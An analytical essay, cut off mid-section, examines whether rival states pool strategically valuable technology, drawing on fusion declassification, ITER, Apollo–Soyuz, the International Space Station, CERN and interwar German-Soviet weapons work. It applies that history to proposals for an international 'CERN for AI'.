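# Why rival states share some technologies and not others, and whether AI could be an exception

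## The claim and the terms it depends on

States that regard each other as military competitors have sometimes built advanced technology together. The United States and Russia are partners in the International Space Station. Both also pay for ITER, an experimental fusion reactor being built in the south of France, along with China, India, Japan, South Korea and the European Union. Rival states seem not to cooperate in this way on weapons, or in industries they believe their economic strength depends on. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a paper on AI policy, makes a similar contrast when it says that adversaries have worked together on verification, the means of checking that the other side keeps an agreement, "even as they competed to build strategically significant technologies". Its example is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which the United States and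 the Soviet Union tested ways of measuring underground nuclear explosions by the tremors they cause.

Whether this contrast is a rule, and how strict a rule, depends on what counts as a rival, as sharing and as a significant technology.

### A weak version and a strong version

The weak version of the claim is that rivals pool less as a technology's strategic value rises. The strong version is that they never pool weapons or the technologies that decide economic strength. Pooling means developing a technology together and sharing the work and the rights to the results. Strategic value is, roughly, how much the technology could change the military or economic balance between the partners.

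One clear case would refute the strong version. The partners must have been rivals when they signed, their governments must have regarded the technology at the time as a weapon or as decisive for their economies, and they must have developed it together, not merely traded in it. The weak version describes a tendency, so exceptions alone would not refute it. It would fail if rivals had pooled the technologies they rated highly about as often as those they rated low. Testing this requires knowing which offers governments turned down as well as which agreements they signed, because a list of signed projects does not show how often rivals had the chance to pool a technology and declined.

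Cost may also explain which technologies rivals share. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, traces the origin of CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, to the price of accelerators, which outgrew the budgets of research groups, then universities, then small European countries. Fusion reactors and space stations are expensive too. Rivals may therefore pool whatever neither wants to pay for alone, and the low strategic value of the famous joint projects, if it was low, may have mattered little. A fair test of the weak version compares technologies of similar cost. If two states could each easily afford a weapon and built it separately, that is poor evidence that its strategic value kept them from cooperating.

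### Who counts as a rival

Colaresi, Rasler and Thompson, in *Strategic Rivalries in World Politics*, define strategic rivals as states whose decision-makers have singled each other out both as competitors and as enemies posing an actual or potential military threat. France and Germany kept competing for leadership in Europe after 1955, but they stopped being rivals because neither still saw the other as a danger to its security. Israel may feel threatened by what happens on Lebanese soil, but the two states are not rivals if Israel does not regard the Lebanese state as a competitor.

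Some scholars instead identify rivals by counting the armed disputes between two states within a given period. Colaresi and his co-authors reject this method because a rivalry can form before any dispute breaks out. *Perceptions of Rivalry*, a study of how people understand the term, raises the question of whether countries much weaker than the United States, such as Iran and North Korea, should count as rivals. The most useful definition for testing the claim is that rival states are those that treat each other as military or strategic competitors when they sign an agreement, whatever they were before or became later.

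The definition excludes many impressive examples. Belfield lists several cases in which countries share military or commercially valuable technology: the F-35 fighter, the American Trident missiles on British submarines, and the CFM56 jet engine, which French and American companies build together. All of these are arrangements among allies. But allies can also be rivals. Colaresi and his co-authors count Greece and Turkey, both NATO members, among the world's lasting rivalries. The United States and Japan in the 1980s were more like France and Germany, because Washington feared Japan's industry, not its military.

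An agreement's date can also rule it out as a case of sharing between rivals. By the same account, the Cold War ended for the United States when the Soviet Union no longer looked competitive or threatening. An agreement that Washington signed with Moscow in the 1990s may therefore not be one between rivals, even though the two are rivals today. *Closing the Gap between Threat and Rival*, an analysis from the US Army War College, names China, Russia and Iran as America's three current rivals.

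### A ladder of cooperation

"Cooperation" covers anything from a joint statement to a jointly owned machine. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) divides it into coordination, where the parties pursue common goals separately and in parallel, and collaboration, where they pursue them jointly. A five-level scale separates the cases more finely.

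1. Exchange of information. One side explains something to the other, or both trade findings, and each keeps its own programme. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon.
2. Sale or licence. A rival buys a product, or the right to make it, and has no part in designing it. American firms have sold China the machines that make computer chips, a trade that Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, discuss because export controls on it would hurt the sellers as well as the buyer.
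3. Parallel work to a common plan. The parties agree on an aim and each carries it out at home. In November 2024 the United States and China agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control, which each has to ensure in its own command system.
4. Joint development. The partners design and build something between them, so that each depends on the others' work. The space station is the usual example.
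5. Joint ownership and control. The partners also hold the result in common and decide together how to run it, as the seven members of ITER do.

Only joint development and joint ownership count as pooling. A government that exchanges information, sells a product or works to a common plan chooses what to hand over, and if relations sour it can stop without losing its own programme. When partners develop something together, each gets the results, their engineers learn from one another in ways that no agreement fully controls, and if one partner leaves, the rest may have an incomplete machine. These consequences are supposed to deter rivals from pooling.

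If trade counted as pooling, the claim would be false, because rivals have traded a commodity as strategic as oil until shortly before they fought. Ding and Dafoe note that the United States supplied about 80 percent of Japan's oil before the embargo of 1941. The Joint Verification Experiment does count as pooling, though the two governments developed a way to measure each other's explosions, which did not improve the explosives.

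The claim is also about what governments do when they are paying attention to a technology. American and Chinese researchers write papers together more than researchers from any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues. In 2015, a team at the research laboratory Microsoft had set up in China in 1998 introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the training of large AI models. The two governments had no joint programme of that kind, and AI first became a topic at their presidents' meetings in 2023. Joint work by firms and universities can make a lot of progress before a government decides that the technology is sensitive, so it is evidence about what happens when states are not paying attention.

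### Strategic value

Ding and Dafoe, two scholars of technology and international politics, ask the related question of which goods and technologies deserve the attention of the highest levels of the state. Their answer is a product of three factors.

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance means economic or military usefulness. Computer chips are a convenient example, because aircraft, radar and electronic warfare systems run on them and many information industries need them.

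An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. When an asset has large externalities, firms and individual branches of the armed forces, left to themselves, give it less attention than the nation needs. A company that buys chips abroad because they are cheap does not account for what the whole country would lose if the supply stopped. A company that improves a chip does not collect all the gains to makers of computers, machine tools and robots. Whoever is ahead in chips also has an advantage, since few firms can pay for the factories and gain the experience to run them.

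Nationalisation here means the degree to which the externality helps one nation at the expense of another. It does not refer to state ownership. Only a small group of firms can design or fabricate the chips that weapons need, so a country that hosts those firms can deny the chips to countries that have no such firms. The benefits of basic medical research, by contrast, spread easily to other countries, including rivals.

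Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on one of them scores zero overall. An infantry platoon needs machine guns, but almost any country can make or buy them, so they are important but not strategic. A brewing technique in which experience gives an advantage might keep out newcomers, but the brewing industry is too small to affect the power of nations. In a simplified table that rates each factor as one or zero, chips score one on all three from 1980 onwards. Ding and Dafoe date nearly all their ratings because an asset's strategic value can change. Steel lost much of its strategic value once the method of making it became standard and spread, which is partly why the United States gave way more readily in trade disputes over steel than over supercomputers.

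The formula needs an adjustment before it can test the claim about rivals. Ding and Dafoe note that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality, since states already take full account of them. That makes sense if the question is what a government is neglecting, but it doesn't mean that two enemies should find it easy to build warheads together. Importance and nationalisation matter most here, because a state considering pooling has to ask how important the technology is and how much the partner could gain at its expense. Externality still helps identify civilian projects whose know-how would spill over into military industry.

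### How the claim could become impossible to refute

In the same table, ITER gets a one for importance, a one for externality and a zero for nationalisation, on the ground that any gains from the reactor will disperse across the 35 nations taking part. The gains will disperse because those nations agreed to share them, so the rating, though reasonable for Ding and Dafoe's purpose, is worthless as evidence about what rivals share. If one country had built the same reactor alone and in secret, the zero might well have been a one. It is therefore circular to call fusion a low-value technology based on ITER and then cite ITER to show that rivals share only low-value technologies. No example could disprove the claim under that method, because even a bomber built jointly by two enemies would be classed as not strategic.

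Judging strategic value by what governments said and wrote when they signed or refused to sign avoids this problem. Colaresi and his co-authors treat rivalry the same way, going by how decision-makers saw a competitor at the time, even if one can argue with hindsight, as with the Soviet Union, that it was much weaker than it seemed.

Fusion shows how far the two views can differ. In 1958 an attempt to set up a European fusion centre modelled on CERN failed. *Fusion divided* (2024), a history of that attempt, traces the resistance to a fear of having to share too much expertise, because of the arms race and the civilian applications that each country hoped to profit from. Competition for money within physics also played a part. The countries were mostly allies, so the episode doesn't test how rivals behave, but it shows that the people making decisions about fusion in the late 1950s did not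 see it as harmless basic science.

The same history bears on cost. R. S. Pease, of the British fusion programme, saw "no pressing need for a single central facility such as that at CERN". Two years later the UK Atomic Energy Authority concluded that closer collaboration was becoming important because the experiments would soon need really large equipment.

Official statements should be read with some care, because a government has a reason to play down what it is giving away when it shares a technology, and to talk up a project it wants money for. Other records can serve as a check, for example by showing whether the same government restricted exports of the technology to the same partner in the year it signed the agreement, or kept its own research secret.

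Governments can also be mistaken. In 1986 the US Department of Commerce reported a $2.6 billion deficit in high-technology trade, and Ding and Dafoe point out that the statistics behind such figures included cash registers and weighing scales. Such errors matter a great deal for judging which industries were strategic, but much less for explaining why a government shared or kept a technology, because officials act on the figures they believe.

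### Why the question matters for AI

Proposals for a "CERN for AI", a publicly funded international laboratory for advanced AI, draw on these precedents. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites CERN, the space station and ITER as projects that include cooperation among geopolitical rivals. It suggests that countries that distrust one another could increase their investments in a joint laboratory step by step, each watching whether the others did the same. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* adds the analogy of Intelsat, which Europeans and Americans set up to run communications satellites.

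Some people who use the slogan are not thinking of rivals. Pataki (2024), in *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, treats CERN as a precedent for a project among European Union members. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that the slogan can mean either a merger of the leading AI companies or another laboratory trying to catch up with them.

Belfield co-authored the paper by Sastry and colleagues, but in a later paper he finds a "serious disanalogy" between advanced AI and the precedents of CERN, ITER and the space station. Those are mainly scientific projects without significant dual-use implications (a dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications). He considers advanced AI arguably a vital strategic asset, and sees a very high risk that a partner would spy on the project or steal its models. He calls a joint American and Chinese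 project "neither feasible nor desirable" and recommends a project among allies modeled on the F-35, whose partners fall into tiers according to how much they pay and how much technology they receive.

Belfield relies on the weak version of the claim when he writes that cooperation between adversaries would be more fraught in AI than at CERN, and he comes close to the strong version when he rules out the joint project altogether. Both arguments depend on what fusion, space stations and particle physics were worth to the governments that agreed to share them. The quarrel of 1958 is reason enough to check what they were worth before accepting either argument.

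## What rivals shared in fusion, space stations and particle physics

### Fusion: secret while it looked close

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. It powers the hydrogen bomb, and since the early 1950s physicists have tried to control it well enough to run a power station. That research began inside the American, British and Soviet weapons programmes, and at first all three governments kept it secret. The Soviet physicists who started work in 1950 believed a reactor might be close, which gave Moscow another reason for secrecy.

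The experiments proved much harder than expected, and the secrecy loosened. When the Soviet leaders Khrushchev and Bulganin visited Britain in April 1956, they brought Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, who gave a detailed lecture on its progress at Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory. Curli (2022), in *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion*, describes the visit as part of a Soviet effort to charm the West after Stalin. In 1958 the British announced a breakthrough in a machine called Zeta, then found that they had misread their results. Curli thinks this embarrassment speeded up declassification. At the end of August the United States and Britain lifted secrecy from their controlled-fusion programmes, and over the next two weeks Soviet scientists presented their own work at a United Nations conference in Geneva. The IAEA (2008), the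 UN's nuclear agency, counts 65 fusion papers at the conference from the United States, 14 from the Soviet Union and 9 from Britain. The Americans also shipped four fusion machines to the conference's exhibition.

By then the governments had concluded that fusion was valuable but a long way off. The American and British announcement, reported in The Press' *Restrictions On Atomic Secrets Eased By Allies* (1958), included a warning that useful power might take many more years of sustained effort. Felice Ippolito, the secretary-general of Italy's nuclear research committee, wrote from Geneva that the leading scientists there considered fusion to be still at a "university stage". Curli reports that Ippolito thought this was probably why the Soviet delegates spoke openly about fusion but said little about other nuclear subjects.

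This is better evidence for the weak version of the claim than any comparison between projects. The technology and the rivals stayed the same between 1950 and 1958, and the biggest change was in how soon the governments expected a payoff. The evidence is not conclusive, because both sides also wanted better relations, and because the papers showed that the programmes had taken similar approaches, so each side gave away less than it might have feared.

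Declassification was also limited to exchanging information. Britain was willing to publish results that its enemies could read, but it was among the opponents of that year's failed attempt at a joint European fusion effort. Curli explains that the British did not want other European countries to share in their privileged arrangements with the United States, or to work with partners who were far behind them.

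Governments were more secretive about laser fusion, a later branch of fusion research in which powerful beams crush a small pellet of fuel. The physics is close to that of a hydrogen bomb. According to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy Is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994), American officials kept significant parts of this work classified until December 1993 because it was relevant both to weapons and to a commercial energy source. The secrecy shut out scientists from allies such as Japan and Germany as well as from rivals.

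### ITER: from a summit to a treaty

Cooperation on fusion between the two blocs consisted mostly of conferences, visits and exchanges until November 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met in Geneva and called for the widest practicable international cooperation in the field. From 1988, American, Soviet, European and Japanese engineers designed a reactor together under the IAEA's auspices. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals then, though relations were improving quickly, and the work went beyond exchange because it produced a single design. But designing a reactor commits a government to far less than building one. Russia had taken the Soviet Union's place by the time the detailed engineering phase began in 1992.

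The construction treaty came much later. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* in Paris on 21 November 2006, and it took effect in October 2007. Some of the signatories were rivals at the time. India and China had fought a war in 1962 and still disputed their border. The Pentagon's Quadrennial Defense Review of February 2006 described China as the power with the greatest potential to compete militarily with the United States. ITER is therefore a stronger case of joint ownership among rivals than its Cold War origins suggest.

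In the preamble, the governments said fusion could in the long term become a "virtually limitless" and economically competitive source of energy. They justified the expense by the prospect of a new energy industry, which nobody had yet.

Europe pays almost half of ITER's construction cost and the other six members split the rest equally, according to project wording reproduced in Law Insider's *The ITER Project Clause Samples*. US ITER (2017), the American project office, put the American share at 9 percent. If the other five pay the same, Europe's share is about 46 percent.

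ITER's members contribute mostly finished components rather than cash, an arrangement called in-kind contribution. Each member has a domestic agency that orders magnets, vessel parts or other equipment to an agreed specification, usually from its own industry, and ships them to France. US ITER reported that about 80 percent of its funding stayed in the United States for design and fabrication. In-kind contribution also supports what engineers call a clean interface, in which each partner builds its own part and shares only what is needed to make the parts fit. A Chinese supplier needs to know the dimensions of the neighbouring component and the loads it will bear, but not how a Japanese factory made it.

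ITER does not keep its members' technical work completely separate. They split production of some components among several members, partly so that more countries would learn to make them, and six of the seven members produced superconducting cable for the main magnets. The organisation's director-general is also responsible for checking that every component is fit for use, which requires technical documents from the suppliers.

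A member that leaves the ITER fusion project cannot take back what it contributed. No member could give notice of withdrawal during the treaty's first ten years, and Europe, as host, cannot withdraw at all. A member that withdraws still owes its share of the construction cost, and the licences it has granted to the others remain valid.

### Who may use ITER's inventions

An annex to the treaty sets out rules on inventions that depend on when and where an invention was made and what the user wants it for. The full text is on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database.

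If a member's laboratory or contractor invents something while working on ITER, that side owns the invention. The member must license it free of charge to all the other members for publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them a licence for commercial fusion, but it may charge for that licence, on terms no worse than it gives anyone else.

ITER members keep ownership of background intellectual property, which is technology they already had or developed outside the project. If a member builds such technology into an ITER component and the others need it to run or repair the machine, they get free licences for public research. These licences don't cover confidential know-how and trade secrets. The ITER Organization may use those to build, operate and repair the reactor, but the owner only has to make its "best efforts" to sell the other members a licence or supply the part. Under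 the treaty, no member has to transfer anything that its export-control laws forbid.

ITER's legal office runs a database in which members declare their inventions so that others can ask for licences (Takano, 2016, *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property*). American companies that want ITER documents can apply to Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which manages the American contribution. But the laboratory cannot release proprietary background material, and anything under export control requires a signed transfer agreement, according to Oak Ridge's *Accessing ITER Information*.

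The members have a weaker duty to share knowledge the more useful it is for building a competing product. They therefore share fully what they learn about operating a burning plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, but much less of what their companies know about manufacturing.

### The breeding blanket

A commercial fusion reactor needs a breeding blanket, a lithium-bearing layer around the plasma that ITER can run without. Most designs burn deuterium, which is easy to extract from water, and tritium, which barely exists in nature. Abdou (2007), in *US ITER Test Blanket Module (TBM) Program*, a presentation to a federal advisory committee, calculated that 1,000 megawatts of fusion power would consume about 56 kilograms of tritium a year. The main civilian source, a Canadian type of nuclear reactor, had produced 27 kilograms in over 40 years. A power station will therefore have to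 make its own tritium in the blanket, where neutrons from the fusion reaction hit lithium nuclei and produce tritium atoms. The blanket also carries away the heat that generates electricity. According to Abdou, nobody had built or tested one by 2007.

Tritium is also used to boost the yield of nuclear warheads. *ITER*, a 2004 paper on the project's implications for nuclear proliferation, argued that building the reactor in Japan would give the Japanese government political and technical justifications for a full-scale national tritium programme.

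Neither the ITER treaty nor its annex mentions breeding blankets, which fall under separate arrangements between the ITER Organization and individual members. Members will test small blanket sections inside the reactor, but they develop these systems themselves and continue to own them (Griffith 2012, *Legal framework for Test Blanket Modules converging*). How far the free research licences extend to blanket inventions therefore depends partly on those arrangements. Much of the know-how, such as a steel recipe that a member developed at home, would probably count as confidential background information, to which the weakest duties apply.

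*The ITER TBM Program* (Giancarli 2025), a presentation by the leader of ITER's blanket team, lists four blanket systems for the first round of tests. Europe, Japan and China each have their own, and Korea and Europe are building the fourth together. India, Russia and the United States contribute only supporting research. The Chinese and Korean-European systems are so alike that engineering alone can't easily explain why both exist. Both cool a lithium ceramic with helium at the same pressure and temperatures, and both use beryllium to multiply the neutrons. Each builder has also developed its own steel, though the compositions are relatively close.

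ITER's *Korea and Europe enter partnership* presents the joint blanket project, agreed in March 2023, as an exceptional example of trust, given the "sensitive and strategic nature" of the technology and its commercial implications. Abdou had warned Washington sixteen years earlier that the other members would not share their preparatory research or test results "unless reciprocated". He was asking for money for an American blanket, so he had reason to stress the disadvantages of staying out. But American fusion scientists later took a similar view in *A Community Plan for Fusion Energy and Discovery Plasma Sciences* (2020). The plan says the information from the blanket tests may be of limited use for designing an American pilot plant, but predicts real gains from ITER's work on tritium fuelling, exhaust and processing, for which the United States is supplying part of the equipment.

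Rivalry does not fully explain this pattern, because Europe and Japan are friends and still build separate blankets. Commercial competition may be enough to keep countries from sharing this knowledge, and testing several designs at once makes sense when no one knows which will work. Even so, the blankets show that joining a project is a crude measure of what a government shares, because rivals can jointly own a reactor and still compete over the component that would make it commercially viable.

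### Apollo–Soyuz: sharing a docking port

John F. Kennedy twice proposed a joint expedition to the Moon, first to Nikita Khrushchev in Vienna in 1961 and then publicly at the United Nations in September 1963, but Moscow did not take up the idea. Khrushchev's son Sergei later recalled that his father feared the Americans would learn how weak the Soviet missile force was. Congress was also reluctant, and barred NASA, the American space agency, from spending money on a joint lunar landing without its consent. Cooperation was difficult partly because a Moon rocket was a matter of national prestige and large rockets were closely related to missiles.

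Nine years later the two governments agreed on a much smaller project, in which an American Apollo spacecraft and a Soviet Soyuz would meet in orbit. The plan was part of a space agreement that Richard Nixon and the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin signed in Moscow on 24 May 1972, two days before the first treaties limiting strategic nuclear arms. The two states were still rivals, but détente was at its height and the Moon race was over. The Soviet Union also had less weakness to hide, because it had by then built a missile force comparable to the American one.

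Earlier docking systems had two different halves, a probe on one ship and a socket on the other, and the American and Soviet versions were incompatible. The joint team designed a port that could mate with another of the same design, so either ship could take the active part in docking. A ring of guides lined up the ships, and latches held them together. The two sides agreed on the shapes and loads where the ports met, and each built its own mechanism behind them. The American version absorbed the shock of contact with hydraulic dampers, and the Soviet one used an electromechanical system.

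The cabin air posed a second problem. Apollo carried pure oxygen at about a third of sea-level pressure, while Soyuz carried ordinary air at full pressure, and a cosmonaut who moved straight from Soyuz to Apollo would have risked decompression sickness. The Americans built a docking module to serve as an airlock between the ships, and the Soviets lowered the pressure in Soyuz to shorten the time crews had to spend in it. The spacecraft docked on 17 July 1975, and the crews visited each other's ships.

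The partners had to share information about more than the docking port. Soviet engineers had to explain to NASA the valve failure that killed the three crew members of Soyuz 11 in 1971, and American astronauts visited the launch site at Baikonur, which the Soviet authorities had long kept closed to foreigners. But neither side gave the other its rocket designs, which the mission did not require. The rivals had divided the work so that each could keep its valuable technology at home.

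The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on the Apollo-Soyuz flight for diplomatic reasons, not to save money. Both could already put people in orbit, the joint flight did not spare either country the expense of its own programme, and they paid extra to cooperate. Soviet designers kept improving the docking system after the American programme moved on, and two decades later NASA bought its Russian successor so that the Space Shuttle could dock with the Russian station Mir.

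### The International Space Station

Russia joined the station by political agreement before it joined by treaty. Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin announced the partnership in Washington on 2 September 1993, and the existing partners, Europe, Japan and Canada, invited Russia to join that December. Fifteen governments signed the current treaty in January 1998. China was not among them, and American law later restricted NASA's cooperation with it.

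The United States had several reasons to want Russia as a partner in its space station. The project was over budget and had survived in the House of Representatives by a single vote in June 1993. Russia had years of experience keeping crews in orbit, and NASA promised that Russian participation would save money and time.

The other reason was to limit the spread of missile technology. The Soviet collapse had left thousands of rocket engineers with little or no pay, and American officials feared that Iran, North Korea or others would hire them. Russia's space agency had also contracted to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them, and the United States imposed sanctions over the deal in 1992. In July 1993 Russia agreed to withhold the manufacturing technology. On the day of the station announcement, Gore and Chernomyrdin also signed a memorandum committing Russia to international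 limits on missile exports. NASA then paid Russia about $400 million for flights to Mir and related work.

The high strategic value of space technology was therefore one of the American government's reasons for cooperating with Russia in 1993. American officials judged that the know-how was more dangerous with unemployed Russian engineers than in a joint project. They could think this way because they no longer saw Russia itself as the main threat. They would have judged differently if they had faced a confident Soviet Union that paid its engineers well.

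The International Space Station's partners depend on one another more than the Apollo and Soyuz crews did. The Khrunichev plant in Moscow built the first module, Zarya, under an American contract. In December 1998, American astronauts joined it in orbit to an American module, Unity, using a port descended from the Apollo–Soyuz design. The Russian segment provides the engines that raise the station's orbit, and the American segment provides much of the electricity, so neither side can easily run the station alone.

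The space station's legal arrangements still follow the boundaries between modules. Each partner registers its own modules and keeps jurisdiction over them, and the law treats an invention made inside a module as if it had been made on that partner's territory. Partners must exchange the data needed to connect the modules and keep the crew safe, but the treaty doesn't require any partner to break its own laws by transferring technology. A country can therefore rely on a Russian module to keep its astronauts alive without learning how Russia makes it.

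### CERN and the Soviet laboratories

CERN's founders were mostly friendly states. Twelve states took part in the conference that approved the laboratory's convention in Paris on 1 July 1953. The list published by Overheid.nl, a Dutch government site, includes Britain, France, Italy and West Germany, along with neutral Sweden and Switzerland. The only communist state on it was Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow in 1948. The convention took effect on 29 September 1954.

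There was some rivalry among CERN's founders. Colaresi and his co-authors date the end of the Franco-German rivalry to 1955, after CERN's founding. Italy and Yugoslavia were quarrelling over the city of Trieste, and both moved troops towards the border in October 1953, three months after the conference. These tensions did not prevent the laboratory's founding. But Europe's most important division was between the Soviet bloc and the West, and neither the Soviet Union nor any of its satellites was a founder.

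The founders also made sure that the laboratory would have little worth keeping secret. Under Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research*, it may have "no concern with work for military requirements", and it must publish its results or make them generally available. Nuclear physics was sensitive in 1953. Britain had tested its first atomic bomb the year before, and the Western occupying powers still restricted nuclear research in West Germany. The founders shared fundamental research and left reactors and weapons to national programmes. The 1958 proposal to move into fusion tested that boundary, and Curli writes that Sweden and Switzerland feared the public would associate CERN with the hydrogen bomb.

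CERN's low strategic value was therefore partly a choice, which complicates its use as evidence. The convention shows that governments were prepared to build a joint laboratory on condition that nobody could gain a secret advantage from it, not that they had judged particle physics worthless. Publishing the results prevented members from gaining such an advantage even over countries outside the organisation.

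The Soviet Union set up a counterpart to CERN in 1956, the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow. Its eleven founders were all communist states and included China and North Korea. Like CERN, it shared research within a bloc. China left in the 1960s, after it became a rival of the Soviet Union.

In July 1967 CERN and the Soviet atomic energy committee agreed to cooperate on an accelerator that Soviet physicists were completing near Serpukhov, south of Moscow. It was more than twice as powerful as CERN's largest. CERN would build equipment to extract the proton beam and sort the particles it produced, and in return its physicists would run experiments there. The accelerator began operating that October and remained the world's most powerful until 1972. Most of CERN's members belonged to NATO and were therefore rivals of the Soviet Union, but the cooperation survived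 the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968.

Western governments paid closer attention to the equipment than to the physics. When the British company ICL wanted to sell large computers to the Serpukhov institute, the United States objected that they could also be used for weapons research. It dropped its objection in 1971, only after Britain agreed to safeguards on their use. The institute could get beam equipment from CERN with much less difficulty. This supports the weak version of the claim, because the partner and the place were the same and the item with more military value faced tighter restrictions.

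### The projects compared

Only some of the joint projects usually listed were agreements between rivals. CERN and Dubna each brought together states that were mostly on the same side, and Russia joined the International Space Station when its relations with Washington were at their friendliest. The remaining examples are the declassification of fusion research, joint work at Serpukhov, Apollo–Soyuz and ITER.

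In each of those cases the partners withheld something more sensitive: weapons physics in 1958, computers at Serpukhov until Britain gave guarantees, rocket designs in the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz mission, and breeding blankets at ITER. Cost probably helps explain why rivals cooperated on ITER and the space station, but it doesn't explain Apollo–Soyuz, or why ITER's members pay for several similar blankets.

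| Project | Agreed | Rivalry at signing | Value as governments saw it | Depth of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | 1953, in force 1954 | Mostly none; Italy and Yugoslavia in dispute | Scientific strength; military work excluded | Joint ownership, with open publication |
| Dubna | 1956 | None; all communist allies | Scientific strength | Joint ownership |
| Fusion declassification | 1958 | Strong, between the blocs | Large but distant | Exchange of information |
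| CERN–Serpukhov | 1967 | Strong, between the blocs | Scientific; some equipment sensitive | Joint experiments, with equipment exchanged for access |
| Apollo–Soyuz | 1972 | Strong, eased by détente | Diplomatic; rockets sensitive | Joint development of the docking system |
| ITER design | 1985 summit, work from 1988 | Still present but fading | Large but distant | Joint development of a design |
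| International Space Station | 1993, treaty 1998 | Largely absent | High, partly because of missile know-how | Joint development of separately owned modules |
| ITER construction | 2006 | Present between some members, such as India and China | Large but distant | Joint ownership of the reactor; blankets mostly separate |

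## Cases where rivals shared weapons technology or key industries

Governments chose projects such as ITER and Apollo–Soyuz partly because they could share them safely, so those projects can't show whether rivals ever pool what they value most. Deals over weapons, spying equipment, rocket engines, steel and nuclear power stations are better evidence. If the strong version of the claim is right and rivals never pool what they value most, each of these deals should turn out to be only a sale, or an agreement between states that were not rivals when they signed it.

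### German weapons on Soviet soil

The Treaty of Versailles (1919) cut the German army to 100,000 men and banned Germany from making aircraft, tanks, submarines and chemical weapons. Soviet Russia came out of its civil war with its arms industry in ruins and no allies among the major powers. The two states normalised relations in 1922, and their armies secretly worked together for the next decade on the weapons the treaty denied to Germany. In *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, the historian Ian Ona Johnson reconstructs this work from Russian and German military archives.

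Much of the cooperation between Germany and the Soviet Union was ordinary business done in secret. German firms leased or equipped Soviet factories, and the Red Army negotiated 255 concessions and technical-aid contracts with them over twelve years. Many of these ventures lost money. The two armies cooperated more closely at their own bases.

In 1925 the German army leased an airfield at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow, where German manufacturers tested banned prototypes. In return, the Soviet air force had access to all the technology at the site and trained its own men alongside the Germans. In August 1926 the two armies signed a contract for joint research on poison gas. The work began near Moscow and moved to a larger site, code-named Tomka, where German and Soviet specialists tested ways of spraying gas from aircraft. Kama, a tank school near Kazan, taught more than 200 German and Soviet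 students. Engineers from Krupp, Daimler and Rheinmetall developed new tanks there, sometimes alongside Soviet engineers.

Both armies adopted each other's designs. A Soviet report to the Politburo credited Kama with a Krupp suspension for the T-28 tank, and with German gun sights and welded construction for several models. The Germans adopted the T-28's three-man turret, which let a crew fire faster. The University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance* quotes Johnson's view that Germany could not have started the Second World War without this work. This is hard to prove, and the Soviets also learned from other countries. Their T-26 tank, for example, was a British design bought from Vickers. But both governments plainly considered the weapons vital.

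The gas programme is a clear case of joint development. At Lipetsk, the Germans ran the base and owned the prototypes, so the arrangement was closer to a lease, with the Soviets receiving technology instead of rent.

It is less clear that Germany and Soviet Russia were rivals. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Origins of World War II* (2022), a review of Johnson's book on the partnership, starts from the puzzle that the two countries' leaders cooperated while preparing for war against each other. In 1919 the German authorities arrested Karl Radek, a senior Bolshevik who had come to help German communists overthrow the government. But Hans von Seeckt, soon to be head of the German army, sought out Radek as a channel to Moscow, and in 1920 he ordered his officers to keep a pro-Soviet attitude. Poland lay between the two countries, and Germany's small army was no threat to Russia.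 They count as rivals under the definition used here because each saw the other as a long-term enemy, but both had more urgent enemies.

Germany and the Soviet Union's main shared adversary was Poland, which had taken land from both and was allied with France. The Soviets raised the possibility of a joint war to partition it, and students at the joint bases dressed their target dummies in Polish uniforms. Germany also needed somewhere to test its engineers' work, and the Soviet Union had the space and needed engineers. Neither country could get much help elsewhere or had much of a technological lead to lose.

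Without this kind of need, even friendly states might share little technology. Johnson contrasts the two outcasts, Germany and the Soviet Union, with Britain and France, which had been wartime allies and both wanted to contain Germany but exchanged little until 1939. In 1938 British officials even decided to withhold basic technical information about the German navy from the French, because passing it on would go against a naval agreement Britain had signed with Hitler.

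The joint German-Soviet bases in the Soviet Union began to close in 1933, after Hitler came to power and felt confident enough to rearm at home. Between 1934 and 1938, Soviet envoys repeatedly offered to renew the partnership, but Germany did not accept. When the two states came together again in August 1939, they mainly traded. Germany promised machine tools, weapons and entire warships, and the Soviet Union promised a million tons of grain and nearly as much oil. They also cooperated on some technical and naval matters, but far less than they had through the earlier joint schools and laboratories. They therefore shared more technology when the danger between them was distant than when it was close. Rivalry may not be the whole explanation, though, because Germany also no longer needed Soviet territory to hide its weapons.

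### American equipment, Chinese mountains

The United States and China had fought each other in Korea, but by the late 1970s both saw the Soviet Union as the greater threat. In early 1979, because of the Iranian revolution, the CIA lost two stations it had used to monitor Soviet missile tests. Western China was an even better place to monitor the test sites from.

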